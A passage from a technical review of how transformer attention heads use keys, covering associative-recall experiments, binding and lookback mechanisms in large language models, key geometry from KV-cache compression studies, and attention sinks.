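|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Seed 1 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Seed 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

A model can be right almost every time even though nearly a third of the second head's attention goes elsewhere, because the output, as with linear memories, only has to be recognisable.

The exact-match and softmax models behaved differently when a cue had several answers, a case neither had seen in training. Brösamle paired each of 64 cues with four answers at different points in the list. The exact-match models gave the latest answer a probability of 0.996 on average, while the softmax models gave it 0.528 and divided most of the rest among the earlier answers and unrelated tokens. Favouring the latest answer is better when a text updates a fact, such as the colour of Ben's car after he repaints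 it, but it discards useful information when all four answers are relevant.

The comparison is not entirely even, because the softmax models needed a curriculum that started with 2 pairs and worked up to 4,096. Without it, they failed to learn even 4 pairs within 100,000 steps. This is unlikely to be a general weakness of softmax attention, since Arora and colleagues' transformers learned lists of 32 pairs without such a curriculum.

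A third set of models shows more clearly why lookups fail on long lists. These models used the soft, backward-working attention throughout, with ordinary real-valued keys, and also trained on 8 pairs. At 4,096 pairs, their accuracy was 0%, 23% and 9%. When Brösamle set every attention share below 0.1 to zero, without further training, all three exceeded 90%. The right keys had mostly scored well enough, so the problem was dispersion rather than misranking. Thousands of small shares had used up the attention before it reached those keys.

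Exact matching has not yet worked as well for language. Brösamle's models with up to 834 million parameters predicted text only as well as softmax transformers a little over half their size, and about 10% of the heads in the largest one never found a match. He considers the training method a first attempt.

### What a table of cosines can show

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) measured the angles between the keys of small trained transformers. In their main task, the model reads examples of a random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols and predicts the output for each new input. The best possible prediction gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared yet. The uncertainty in a six-layer transformer's predictions was within 0.003 bits of the correct value.

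The keys for different input symbols in its first layer had an average absolute cosine of 0.052. Agarwal and colleagues compare this with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions and conclude that training made the keys 37% more orthogonal. But the expected value for random vectors is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

which is 0.058 for d = 192. Against that baseline the reduction is only about 10%. In a second task, where the model tracks a hidden state, the average was 0.061. If that figure covers the model's full width of 256, the keys were slightly less orthogonal than random ones, which would average 0.050. The keys are nearly orthogonal in both cases, but training may have had little to do with it.

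Another problem is that 192 is the width of the whole model. Each of its six heads would normally have only 32 coordinates, and a head compares queries and keys using only its own coordinates. Two keys can be at right angles across all 192 coordinates and still overlap strongly within a head, if a positive overlap in one head cancels a negative one in another. Random keys with 32 coordinates would have an average absolute cosine of 0.14. But 20 keys can all be at exact right angles in 32 dimensions, so training could have produced perfect orthogonality if it had been useful.

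Small cosines between a head's keys show that a query could single out one key, provided the keys are about equally long. They don't show that the head ever produces such a query. High cosines are also inconclusive, because a vector shared by all the keys can cause them without affecting the lookup, and in the first layer of Brösamle's models identical keys were part of the solution.

The task also gives reason for caution. Agarwal and colleagues define it so that no input occurs twice in a sequence. The model has to track which outputs have already appeared, but it never needs to find an earlier pair by its input, and distinct keys for the input symbols would help with that kind of lookup. They also trained a transformer on associative recall, which reached 100% accuracy, but their cosines come from the models for the other two tasks.

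An ablation gives stronger evidence that the first layer matters. Removing one head there damaged the predictions far more than removing any other head. But the ablation removed the head's queries, keys and values together, so the damage could come from losing the content the head moves rather than the angles between its keys. Testing whether the angles matter would require changing the keys while leaving the values unchanged.

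## How do large language models point at facts in their context?

Suppose a prompt contains the facts "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and then asks what Bob eats. To answer, a head at the end of the prompt has to attend to "pear" and return its content. An induction head can't do this alone, because it would match the question's "Bob" with the earlier one and return the next word, "eats". A query could match the key at "pear" by Bob's name, if an earlier head copied it there, by the fact's position as second in the list, or by the identity of the pear itself.

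In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model gives each entity and its attribute a shared label, called a binding ID, that doesn't depend on the words themselves. Bob and the pear would share one label, and Alice and the apple another. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the activations of two attributes, such as the apple and the pear, the model still paired each attribute with its original entity. The model was therefore matching labels in the activations, regardless of their position in the text.

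Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a subspace of the activations that encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear. They called this information the ordering ID, and changing it made the model answer with a different attribute. If every person eats only one thing, the two kinds of label are interchangeable.

### The lookback mechanism

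In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how models use ordering IDs to get from the facts to the answer, a pattern they call a lookback. In the running example, the model would mark Bob as the second person and the pear as the second food. An attention head copies Bob's ordering ID to the position of "pear", where it serves as an address. When the question mentions Bob, the model copies the same ID to the end of the prompt, where it serves as a pointer. A head there computes its query from the pointer and its key at "pear" from the address. The query and key have a high dot product, so the head attends to "pear" and fetches the information stored there, called the payload.

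The payload of this first lookup is the pear's ordering ID. A second lookback uses that ID as its pointer, returns to the same position and fetches the word itself. In an induction head, the pointer is instead the current token.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might produce this arrangement because a model processes the facts before it has any information about the question. It therefore helps to store an address beside anything the model might need to answer a later question.

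They tested the idea on short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to answer with what one character believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character couldn't know. When neither character could see the other's actions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.2% of the questions correctly, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct 88.3% and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 96.2%. Each experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly.

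The experiments are interchange interventions, which copy an internal vector from one run of the model into another, as in Arora and colleagues' test of small models. Each experiment uses two stories and measures how often the model's answer changes in the way the proposed mechanism predicts.

One experiment tests whether the vector at the final token contains the answer or only a pointer to it. The first story's drinks are beer and coffee, and the right answer is coffee, the second drink. The second story has new drinks, and the right answer is tea, the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the final token from the second story into the first. If that vector contains the answer, the model should answer "tea". If it contains only a pointer to the first drink, the model should follow the pointer in the first story and answer "beer", which is not the right answer to either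 story.

Both outcomes occurred, at different layers. In Llama-3-70B, copying the vector at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". After layer 56, it produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The table shows where the other parts of the mechanism had their predicted effects in that model.

| What the intervention exchanged | Layers with the predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Ordering IDs at the characters and containers | 20–34 |
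| Addresses and payloads at the drinks | 33–38 |
| Pointer to the drink, at the final token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself, at the final token | after 56 |

For the result in the first row, Prakash and colleagues held the vectors at the drinks fixed so that only the pointer changed. When they didn't, the pointer and the address both changed and still matched, so the answer mostly stayed the same. This is good evidence that the answer depends on a match between two copies of the same information.

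However, when a story has only two drinks, a disturbance that merely stops the model from giving the right answer could often produce the predicted one by chance. Prakash and colleagues repeated the main experiments in Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, containers and drinks, and found the same mechanism. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although three facts are still very few.

### Three routes to the same answer

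In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 facts. They found three routes to an answer. The positional route finds a fact by its place in the list, as ordering IDs do. The lexical route finds it by the word in the question, here "Bob". The reflexive route uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

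The three routes normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of prompts for which the routes lead to different answers. The running example, extended to four people, shows how.

| | First fact | Second fact | Third fact | Fourth fact | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Alice, apple | Bob, pear | Carol, plum | Dave, fig | What does Dave eat? |
| Other prompt | Bob, apple | Alice, plum | Carol, pear | Dave, fig | What does Alice eat? |

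The intervention copies the last token's vector from the other prompt into the original one. A positional pointer to the second fact would then change the answer to the pear, a lexical pointer to Alice would change it to the apple, and a reflexive pointer to the plum would change it to the plum. If the copied vector has no effect, the answer remains the fig.

In lists of 20 facts, the positional route almost fully determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last fact, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers matched none of the three routes but came from facts near the indicated position, so the positional pointer seems to be imprecise rather than absent. In two models tested with every list length from 3 to 20, the positional route's influence in the middle declined as facts were added. Padding the shorter lists with filler sentences to the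 length of a 20-fact list barely changed this pattern, so the number of facts mattered more than the number of tokens.

In the middle, the lexical route dominated when the answer came last in its fact, as "pear" does in "Bob eats the pear", and the reflexive route dominated when the answer came first. The difference arises because attention runs only backward, so a key can contain information only from its own position and earlier ones. The key at "pear" can contain Bob's name. If the question is who eats the pear, the answer is "Bob", but the key at "Bob" can't contain "pear", which comes later. Instead, the position of "pear" stores a pointer back to "Bob". The question's "pear" retrieves this pointer, and a head at the end of the prompt follows it.

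Blocking attention between selected positions supported this account. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the question's word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it, accuracy on questions that rely on the reflexive route fell to 6%. On questions that rely on the lexical route, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked the word's attention to all the entities in the list at every layer. Unlike a reflexive pointer, which needs an extra lookup, a lexical pointer can come directly from the word in the question.

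Another experiment showed that the reflexive pointer isn't just the answer itself. When the other prompt's answer didn't occur in the original list, copying the vector from just before retrieval didn't make the model produce that answer, but copying the vector from one layer later did. The earlier vector therefore contained a pointer that had no target in the original list, and the later vector contained the answer.

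The 20% figure describes which route determines the model's answer when the routes conflict, not how accurate the model is. When the researchers made the positional route point to the same fact as the lexical or reflexive route, the model consistently chose that fact.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula for the logit of the answer from fact i (the logit is the model's score for a word before the final softmax):

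$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i \mid i_P,\sigma^2) \;+\; w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} \;+\; w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the facts that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise a single fact, while the positional term is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the place in the list. Widening the curve from σ = 1 to σ = 3 lowers its peak by a factor of 3 but shrinks the gap between the peak and the neighbouring facts by a factor of about 22, so a modest widening can leave almost no gap.

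For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. An exact positional pointer alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every fact the same probability. Dropping the lexical term reduced the score from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last in its fact, and dropping the reflexive term reduced it from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer came first. Each comparison uses probabilities averaged over 150 interventions, so the scores don't measure how often the formula predicts individual answers correctly.

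### Addresses shared across contexts

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, asked whether "the second fact" has the same representation in every context. The proposed equation for the residual vector at the last token of the prompt is

$$h(C,q) = c_C + a_{p(q)} + \varepsilon$$

where $c_C$ depends on the context C, p(q) is the place in the list of the fact that question q is about, and ε is an error. Each vector $a_p$ is a fact address, and all contexts share the same set. If the question changes from what Alice eats to what Bob eats, $c_C$ cancels and the vector changes by $a_2 - a_1$. Zhou averages this change over many contexts and calls the result the ordinal vector.

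The equation predicts that if the two facts trade places, the change in the vector from Alice's question to Bob's will reverse direction. If the vector represented the people instead, the direction would stay the same. The cosine between the changes in the two orders was −0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, −0.82 in Gemma-3-4B and −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the change nearly reversed in all three models.

In the main experiments, prompts listed four facts. Zhou estimated the fact addresses from some sets of names and foods, then measured how much of the variation between questions those addresses explained for other sets. Zhou also added the ordinal vector once, at a single layer, to the vector for a different question. For example, adding $a_2 - a_1$ after the question about Alice should produce Bob's food. Random vectors of the same length produced the intended food in at most 0.01% of cases.

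| Percent | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out variance explained by fact addresses | 66 | 29 | 49 |
| Ordinal vector produces the intended answer | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| The model's own vector for the intended question does | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |

Zhou also replaced the whole vector with one from a context that had different names and foods. If that context's question was about its second fact, the model should answer with the second food in the original context. This worked 80.9%, 72.0% and 51.3% of the time in the three models. On the same prompts, adding the ordinal vector worked 55.5%, 44.3% and 25.8% of the time.

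The addresses correspond to the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the vector for a question was closer to the address for the fact's place than to the address for the name's place. The addresses also reflect order rather than distance in tokens. When Zhou inserted filler so that order and distance indicated different facts, the ordinal vector mostly selected the fact indicated by order.

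This organisation appears early in training. After OLMo-2-7B had trained on 5 billion tokens, reversing the facts left the direction of the change almost the same (cosine 0.98), as if the vector represented the person. By 42 billion tokens the cosine had fallen to −0.61, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

### How well the accounts agree

In all three accounts, the last token first holds a pointer, which the answer replaces in later layers. They also agree that the pointer encodes order of mention. The agreement isn't fully independent, since Geiger worked on both the lookback study and *Mixing Mechanisms*, but Zhou reached the same conclusion with different prompts and a different kind of intervention.

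Zhou and Gur-Arieh and colleagues differ on the role of names. Zhou concludes that models represent the fact in question by its order of mention, not by the name in the question, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues find that the name often decides the answer in the middle of a list. Much of this difference comes from the experiments. Zhou's ordinal vector is an average over many names, which removes anything specific to one name, and a vector from a context with other names can't contain a usable lexical pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that models used the positional route when the word that another pointer referred to was missing.

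The lexical route may also explain why replacing the whole vector worked better than adding the ordinal vector, though nobody has tested this directly. Adding $a_2 - a_1$ moves the positional pointer from Alice's fact to Bob's but leaves any pointer to Alice's name in place, whereas replacing the whole vector removes both.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found strong positional pointers at both ends of lists. In Zhou's lists of eight facts, the addresses crowded together towards the end. The distance between the last two was 0.44 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.13 times in Gemma and 0.25 times in Llama. The ordinal vector reached the first fact most reliably, and success usually rose only slightly at the last. The last address has neighbours on only one side, which leaves fewer ways to miss it, but that doesn't obviously offset the crowding. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on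 lists of four, six and eight facts, so different models or list lengths can't fully explain the different results. Their interventions also differed, with Gur-Arieh and colleagues copying whole vectors between prompts and Zhou adding an average difference.

It is also unclear how widely models reuse these addresses. Zhou found nearly the same address subspace for six relations, such as eating, owning and visiting. The ordinal vector from lists still worked in short paragraphs, but Qwen's success rate fell from 80.5% on lists to 44.5% on paragraphs with the same facts. Prakash and colleagues found the same kind of pointer in a second collection of stories, but in a substantially different subspace. So a model may use order of mention in many kinds of text without always encoding it in the same direction.

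### From the residual stream to the keys

Most of this evidence concerns the residual stream, from which heads compute queries and keys. Prakash and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and Zhou change residual vectors. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) also changes them, swapping average binding IDs at the position of the entity in the question and testing the effect on entities that didn't contribute to the averages.

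An attention head can match only what its query and key matrices preserve. Suppose the order component of a residual vector is ten times as long as the name component, so that it accounts for 99% of their combined squared length. If the query matrix shrinks the order component to a tenth of its length and triples the name component, the name component is three times as long as the order component in the query. Zhou found that the name in the question added at most 0.10 to the share of variance that fact addresses explained, but such a small component could still have a large effect on the attention scores.

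Changing a residual vector at "pear" can also alter both the key and the value at that position. Prakash and colleagues did this deliberately when they exchanged addresses and payloads, but their experiment therefore can't show which change redirected the answer. They also compared the pointer's subspace with the weights of the query matrices and found that heads in later layers align with it most strongly. This comparison shows which heads could use the pointer, but it doesn't measure their attention scores.

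More direct tests intervene after the projection. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) estimates a direction for each binding ID in the queries and keys of selected heads in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaging over 100 prompts with random words. It then changes the binding IDs in the keys but not in the query. If the heads match binding IDs, attention should follow the moved ID. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports separate subspaces for order and for words, and changing the keys in both subspaces moved most of the attention. At least some heads therefore seem to use both order and words as addresses.

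### Errors in long lists

If positional addresses crowd together, a query for a fact in the middle of a list will score the neighbouring facts almost as highly. In Qwen, the ordinal vector's overall success rate fell from 75.6% in lists of four facts to 33.7% in lists of eight. Across models and list lengths, the distance between an address and its nearest neighbour accounted for most of the variation in success (R² = 0.82). The model's own vector for the intended question still worked well at every length, so crowding doesn't by itself make answers wrong. The lexical and reflexive routes can separate facts that the positional route confuses.

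Errors should become more likely when those routes are weak, for example when two people are called Bob or when the question describes Bob without naming him. The wrong answers should then come mostly from nearby facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw this pattern when they removed the words that the other two pointers pointed to, though they edited vectors rather than collecting natural mistakes.

About 10,000 tokens of filler among the facts also weakened the lexical route and made the positional pointer very diffuse in the first half of the list, except at the first fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. If the diffuse pointer gives Carol's key a higher score than Bob's, lowering the attention temperature can't correct the error, because it doesn't change which key ranks higher.

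## What do the keys of large language models look like?

In large language models, most of a head's keys point in roughly the same direction, not in random directions as assumed in the packing argument. The keys also vary along fewer directions than the head has coordinates.

Much of the evidence comes from work on reducing memory use. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the text. To shrink the cache, researchers look for properties of the keys that show which ones the model doesn't need.

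### A crowd of similar keys

In *KEYDIFF*, Park, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared the keys in each head with their mean, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Most keys were at a small angle to the mean key, as were most queries to the mean query. The mean key and the mean query had a negative cosine similarity in every head.

A typical score is therefore negative. A low score shared by all keys cancels in the softmax, so it doesn't weaken attention, but it lets a key that points elsewhere outscore the others by more. With d = 64 and all vectors of length 8, keys at a cosine of −0.5 to the query score −4, and a key in the query's own direction scores 8. The gap of 12 gives that key a weight of 0.99 among about 1,600 keys. If the other keys were at right angles to the query, they would score 0, and the gap of 8 would give the same weight among only 31 keys.

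To score well, a key has to leave the crowd. If a query is 120 degrees from the mean key and 60 degrees from some other key, the two keys must be at least 60 degrees apart. Park and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. Write α for the cosine between the query and the mean key $\bar k$, and β for the cosine between the query and a key k. Their bound can be rearranged to

$$\cos(k,\bar k) \;\leq\; 1-\tfrac12(\beta-\alpha)^2$$

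With α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, the right side is 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. They combine this with a lower bound on the cosine between a query and any key that receives a large weight, but that bound rules out almost nothing at realistic vector lengths. For a weight of 0.99 and vectors of length √128 in 128 dimensions, it only requires a cosine above −0.98.

The geometry doesn't guarantee the reverse, because a key could differ from the others in a direction unrelated to the queries, and it would then score no better than moderately. But Park and colleagues found that the keys at the widest angle to the mean key are closely aligned with the mean query. They also ranked keys by how little each key resembles the others and by how much attention it receives. The rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.94, and was between 0.895 and 0.966 in each of the 24 layers they list.

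This high correlation shows which keys receive attention in general, but not which key a particular query, such as a question about Ben's car, would select.

Park and colleagues used this finding to build KeyDiff, a method that deletes the keys most similar to the mean key. They tested it on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts. Two Llama models lost at most 0.04% of their accuracy when the cache could hold 8,192 tokens, and at most 1.5% when it could hold 6,144. Nearly half of the prompts fit into 8,192 tokens anyway, which makes the first result less impressive.

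### How many dimensions the keys use

Similar keys could still spread widely around their mean. Principal component analysis measures this spread by subtracting the mean key from each key and finding the directions along which the results vary most.

Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Loki*, applied it to the keys of 11 language models. In models with d = 128, about 80 directions accounted for 90% of the variance. They compare this with the full 128, but even keys that varied equally in every direction would need only 116 to reach 90%. The models' keys therefore need about 30% fewer directions, a moderate reduction. The figures for each layer were similar across three collections of text, and the first layers of most models needed the fewest directions.

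Most of these models encode position with rotary embedding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that grows with the position. The keys usually needed fewer directions before this rotation than after it. One likely reason is that the rotation turns a vector shared by all keys into a different vector at each position, so subtracting the mean no longer removes it completely.

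Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, made a stricter comparison in nine models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. He measured the share of variance among the keys of a 128-token passage that lies in the top eight directions, and compared that share with two artificial baselines. The table gives the percentages for five of the models, averaged over layers.

| Model | Head dimension | Real keys | Shuffled keys | Gaussian keys |
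|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 77.4 | 51.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 64 | 73.7 | 41.5 | 29.4 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 29.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 256 | 57.2 | 37.0 | 16.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 80 | 75.3 | 53.9 | 26.2 |

The Gaussian baseline is necessary because variance in small samples looks concentrated by chance. If variance were spread equally across 64 directions, any eight would hold 12.5% of it, but the top eight in a sample of 128 random keys hold 29.4%. The top eight directions of the real keys hold far more than that in every model.

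The shuffled baseline is harder to interpret. Balasubramanian describes it as permuting the token positions within each passage. But the percentages don't depend on the order of the keys, so reordering whole key vectors couldn't change them. The shuffling must have disturbed something else, such as the alignment between coordinates or the text itself before the model read it. He attributes the difference between real and shuffled keys to token order, but whether that follows depends on what he shuffled. The comparison with Gaussian keys doesn't have this problem. Balasubramanian is the paper's only author, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement.

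The percentages also limit how close to orthogonal the keys can be after their mean is subtracted. In GPT-2 XL, eight of 64 directions hold 73.7% of the variance. If the centred keys are about equally long, the typical cosine between them must therefore be at least 0.25. Random keys have a typical cosine of 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.25 in 16.

Lower-dimensional keys also produce simpler scores. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, subtracted each query's mean score from its other scores, which removes the effect of any vector that all keys share. Twenty directions then accounted for 98% of the variance in the scores in passages of 256 tokens, and 96% in passages of up to 1,024 tokens. The other directions may still matter, because variance mostly reflects the largest differences between scores, and a lookup may depend on a small difference.

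### Lengths that seem to disagree

Published statements about key length sound contradictory. Dehghankar and Asudeh measured lengths from 0.37 to 923 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and conclude that keys are far from uniform. Park and colleagues write that lengths cluster tightly around a fixed value. Lee also found them nearly uniform, using a quantity he calls key incoherence:

$$\mu_K = \frac{\max_j \lVert k_j\rVert^2}{\frac1n\sum_j \lVert k_j\rVert^2}$$

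One measure of how much key lengths vary within a head is the squared length of the longest key divided by the average squared length. It is 1 if all keys are equally long and n, the number of keys, if all but one have zero length. It averaged 1.5 over 5,888 heads in 16 models, so the longest key is typically only 22% longer than the root-mean-square length.

The measurements differ mainly in what they pool.

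| Source | Keys compared with one another | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dehghankar and Asudeh | All keys in 28 layers, four sets of keys per layer and 193 positions of one text | Longest is about 2,500 times the shortest |
| Lee | Keys at different positions in the same head | Longest is about 1.2 times the root-mean-square length |
| Balasubramanian | Keys in the same model, with results averaged over layers | Standard deviation is 15% to 31% of the mean |
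| Park and colleagues | Keys across heads and layers | Most have a similar length |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the average key length varied by a factor of 17 between layers, 2.5 between the sets of keys in a layer, and 1.4 between positions. A softmax only compares keys within a head, so differences between layers and heads can't make one token outscore another. We can therefore infer little about any single lookup from the factor of 2,500. The three smaller factors multiply to only about 60, so some individual keys must be much longer or shorter than the averages.

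Lee also found a value of about 1.5 in untrained models, where layer normalisation keeps the residual vectors at similar lengths, so the value in trained models isn't evidence that training has made the keys uniform. Random Gaussian keys with 64 coordinates would give about 1.55 among 256 positions. Lee writes that the value for random keys approaches 1 as the text grows, but for a fixed head dimension it rises slowly, because the longest key in a larger sample tends to be longer. A few trained heads were exceptions. The largest value was 26, in one head of OPT-350m, where the longest key was about five times the root-mean-square length.

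Short keys also have little effect on key incoherence. If 255 keys have length 10 and one has length 0.1, key incoherence is 1.004. This may help to reconcile Lee's result with Balasubramanian's standard deviations, which are well above the 8.8% expected for random keys with 64 coordinates. If the longest keys are only a little longer than average but the lengths vary this much, some keys must be much shorter than average.

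In ordinary attention, a key's length multiplies its score, so Balasubramanian can't be right to interpret the variation in length as information that the dot product discards.

### Why shorter keys often get more attention

*A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (Devoto, Zhao et al., 2024) found that the keys with the smallest L2 norms in Llama-2-7B usually receive the most attention. Typical examples were the keys for the start-of-text marker and full stops. The relationship was weak in the first two layers and in some layers around the twelfth, but strong in most others.

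When Devoto and colleagues deleted the longest half of the cached keys in every layer but the first two, the models' predictions of Wikipedia text didn't get worse. In a test that hides a passkey in a long text, a version of Llama-2-7B still found the passkey every time with only the shortest 10% of the keys, but never with only the longest keys.

This seems to contradict the earlier calculation that long keys draw more attention overall. But that calculation assumed queries that point equally in all directions, and real queries don't. Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Filters*, explain the finding with the typical angle between queries and keys. Let u be the main direction that a head's queries share. Averaged over queries, the dot product with key j is then approximately

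$$\mathbb{E}_i\,[\,q_i\cdot k_j\,] \;\approx\; \kappa\,(k_j\cdot u) \;=\; \kappa\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos(k_j,u)$$

where κ is a positive constant for the head. In the vast majority of heads, the typical cosine between the keys and u is negative, which agrees with what Park and colleagues found. A shorter key then has a less negative score.

For example, take a head with d = 64 and a query of length 8, so that each score is the key's length times its cosine with the query. Suppose 99 keys have length 8, one has length 4, and all 100 have a cosine of −0.5. The 99 longer keys score −4 and the short one scores −2, so the short key receives a weight of 0.07, about seven times as much as each of the others. If all the cosines were +0.5 instead, the scores would be 4 and 2, and the short key's weight would be 0.0014.

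Shortness alone can't raise a key's weight much further. A key of length zero would score 0, giving it a weight of 0.36 in the first case. To score above zero, a key has to point towards the query.

If this explanation is right, a key's projection onto u should predict the attention it receives better than its length does, because length leaves out the angle. Godey and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.2-1B by comparing both quantities with the average attention each position receives from later ones. The projection had a clearly higher rank correlation with attention in most heads. They also used each quantity to choose which keys to keep when shrinking the cache of Llama-3.1-8B to a 64th of its size. The model found a fact planted in a long text 91% of the time on average when they chose keys by projection, and less often when they kept the shortest keys.

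The direction u hardly depended on the texts used to estimate it, so it is mostly a property of the head. If the explanation is right, short keys should receive less attention than long ones in the minority of heads where the typical cosine is positive. Checking those heads separately would show whether the sign of the cosine is responsible.

### Attention sinks

The most extreme case is the attention sink, a position, usually the first token, that draws a large share of the attention but contributes little content. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads met this criterion on ordinary text. Even with randomly chosen tokens, 91% did, so the first token doesn't need to be meaningful.

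The first token's key is unusual in its direction. In Llama-3-8B, it is much shorter than the average key, but its cosine with the queries at later positions is far higher. In the earlier example of 99 keys that score −4, a key of length 2, a quarter as long as the others, scores 1.6 if its cosine is 0.8, and so receives a weight of 0.73.

Gu and colleagues trace the direction of the first token's key to the residual stream. The first token can attend only to itself, so its residual vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. From about the second layer on, a few of its coordinates become enormous. Layer normalisation then rescales the vector, which keeps those coordinates large and shrinks the others. The key computed from this vector therefore points away from the other keys.

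When a text consists of one repeated token, every position has the same residual vector as the first in models that encode position only inside the attention scores, such as Llama. Each position therefore produces a sink key, and attention spreads across all the positions. In Llama-3-8B, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell to 0% on such texts. In GPT-2 XL, which adds a learned position vector to each token, the share fell only from 77% to 62%.

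Devoto and colleagues noticed that short keys in Llama-2-7B, such as that of the start marker, have large values in a few coordinates and values near zero in the rest. When they set those few coordinates to zero, the attention maps changed considerably, but zeroing random coordinates did not have this effect. This supports the idea that these keys draw attention because of their direction, although the evidence consists of example maps rather than a measured effect on the model's predictions.

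A sink is useful because softmax weights have to add up to 1. Suppose nothing in the text about Ann, Ben and Cleo is relevant to the current position, and their three keys all score 0. The head would still return a meaningless (6.67, 6.67). A sink with a score of 4 and a value of zero would take 95% of the weight and shrink the output to (0.35, 0.35), so the head would add almost nothing to the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B, the value of the first token is indeed much shorter than other values.

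The sink also sets a threshold for real matches. If Ben's key scores 4, as in the original lookup, it now shares the weight with the sink and gets only 0.49. It needs a score of about 8 to reach 0.98. As an example of how high the threshold can be in practice, Lee reports that the first token in one head of Llama-3.2-1B scored 6.1 above the mean on average. If the other 255 keys in his passage all had the same score, this lead would give the sink a weight of about 0.64.

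A model designer could provide the same function with a key bias, a learned key that belongs to no token. If its value were zero, it would add a term to the softmax's denominator and nothing to the output. Gu and colleagues trained small models and concluded that a sink acts much like such a bias, storing surplus attention without contributing to the values. When they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which weights each key separately without making the weights add up to 1, models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks. The softmax's normalisation therefore seems to be at least part of the cause.

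In the default training run, attention sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Changing the training data or the loss function could move them to another position, so they do not always form at the first token.

### Finding one key in the crowd

Keys like these are far from the near-orthogonal ideal, but the mean key cancels in the softmax, so it doesn't stop a head from retrieving a particular item. The mean query gives each key the same advantage or disadvantage in every lookup. This is the part that KeyDiff and Q-Filters estimate, and it is largest for sinks. To favour Ben's key for a question about Ben and Cleo's for a question about Cleo, a head has to use the remainders, which are what is left of each query and key after subtracting the mean. (Rotary embedding makes this split approximate, because it turns the shared vectors by a different angle at each position.)

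Lookup therefore depends on how much the keys' remainders differ, and they overlap more than random vectors would. The overlap calculated for GPT-2 XL matches that of random vectors in 16 dimensions. Among 4,096 such vectors, the closest competitor to a given key would typically have a cosine of about 0.75 with it, compared with 0.42 in 64 dimensions. The right key would then need a score of about 26, instead of 14.5, to receive a weight of 0.99.

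So the lookup is still possible, but it needs much longer vectors. Veličković and colleagues measured heads in two Gemma models, and only those with the widest spread of scores could do this lookup. Most heads probably don't isolate a single token among thousands. In a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, Dehghankar and Asudeh found that half of the attention fell on an average of 3.9% of the keys, or about 30 to 110 tokens at the lengths they tested.

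Real lookups can also be easier than this calculation suggests. When a query looks for the colour of Ben's car, the key for that car has to score higher than the keys for other cars in the text, but most of the remaining keys may already score far lower. Training can also place the differences that matter along directions with little of the total variance. Singhania and colleagues selected keys using a quarter to a half of the principal directions, then computed exact scores for those keys. In one setting, average accuracy across eight models fell by 6.8%. Some of that loss may come from small differences in the discarded directions, though ignoring most of the keys may also have contributed.

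A key's popularity across queries can't replace its match with a specific query. Dehghankar and Asudeh asked several Llama and Qwen models to add up a short list of numbers, and blocked attention to one token at a time. Blocking one of the numbers changed the answer much more often than blocking an irrelevant word. Every number matters for the sum, whether or not its key stands out from the other keys.

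## How can one test what a head's keys encode?

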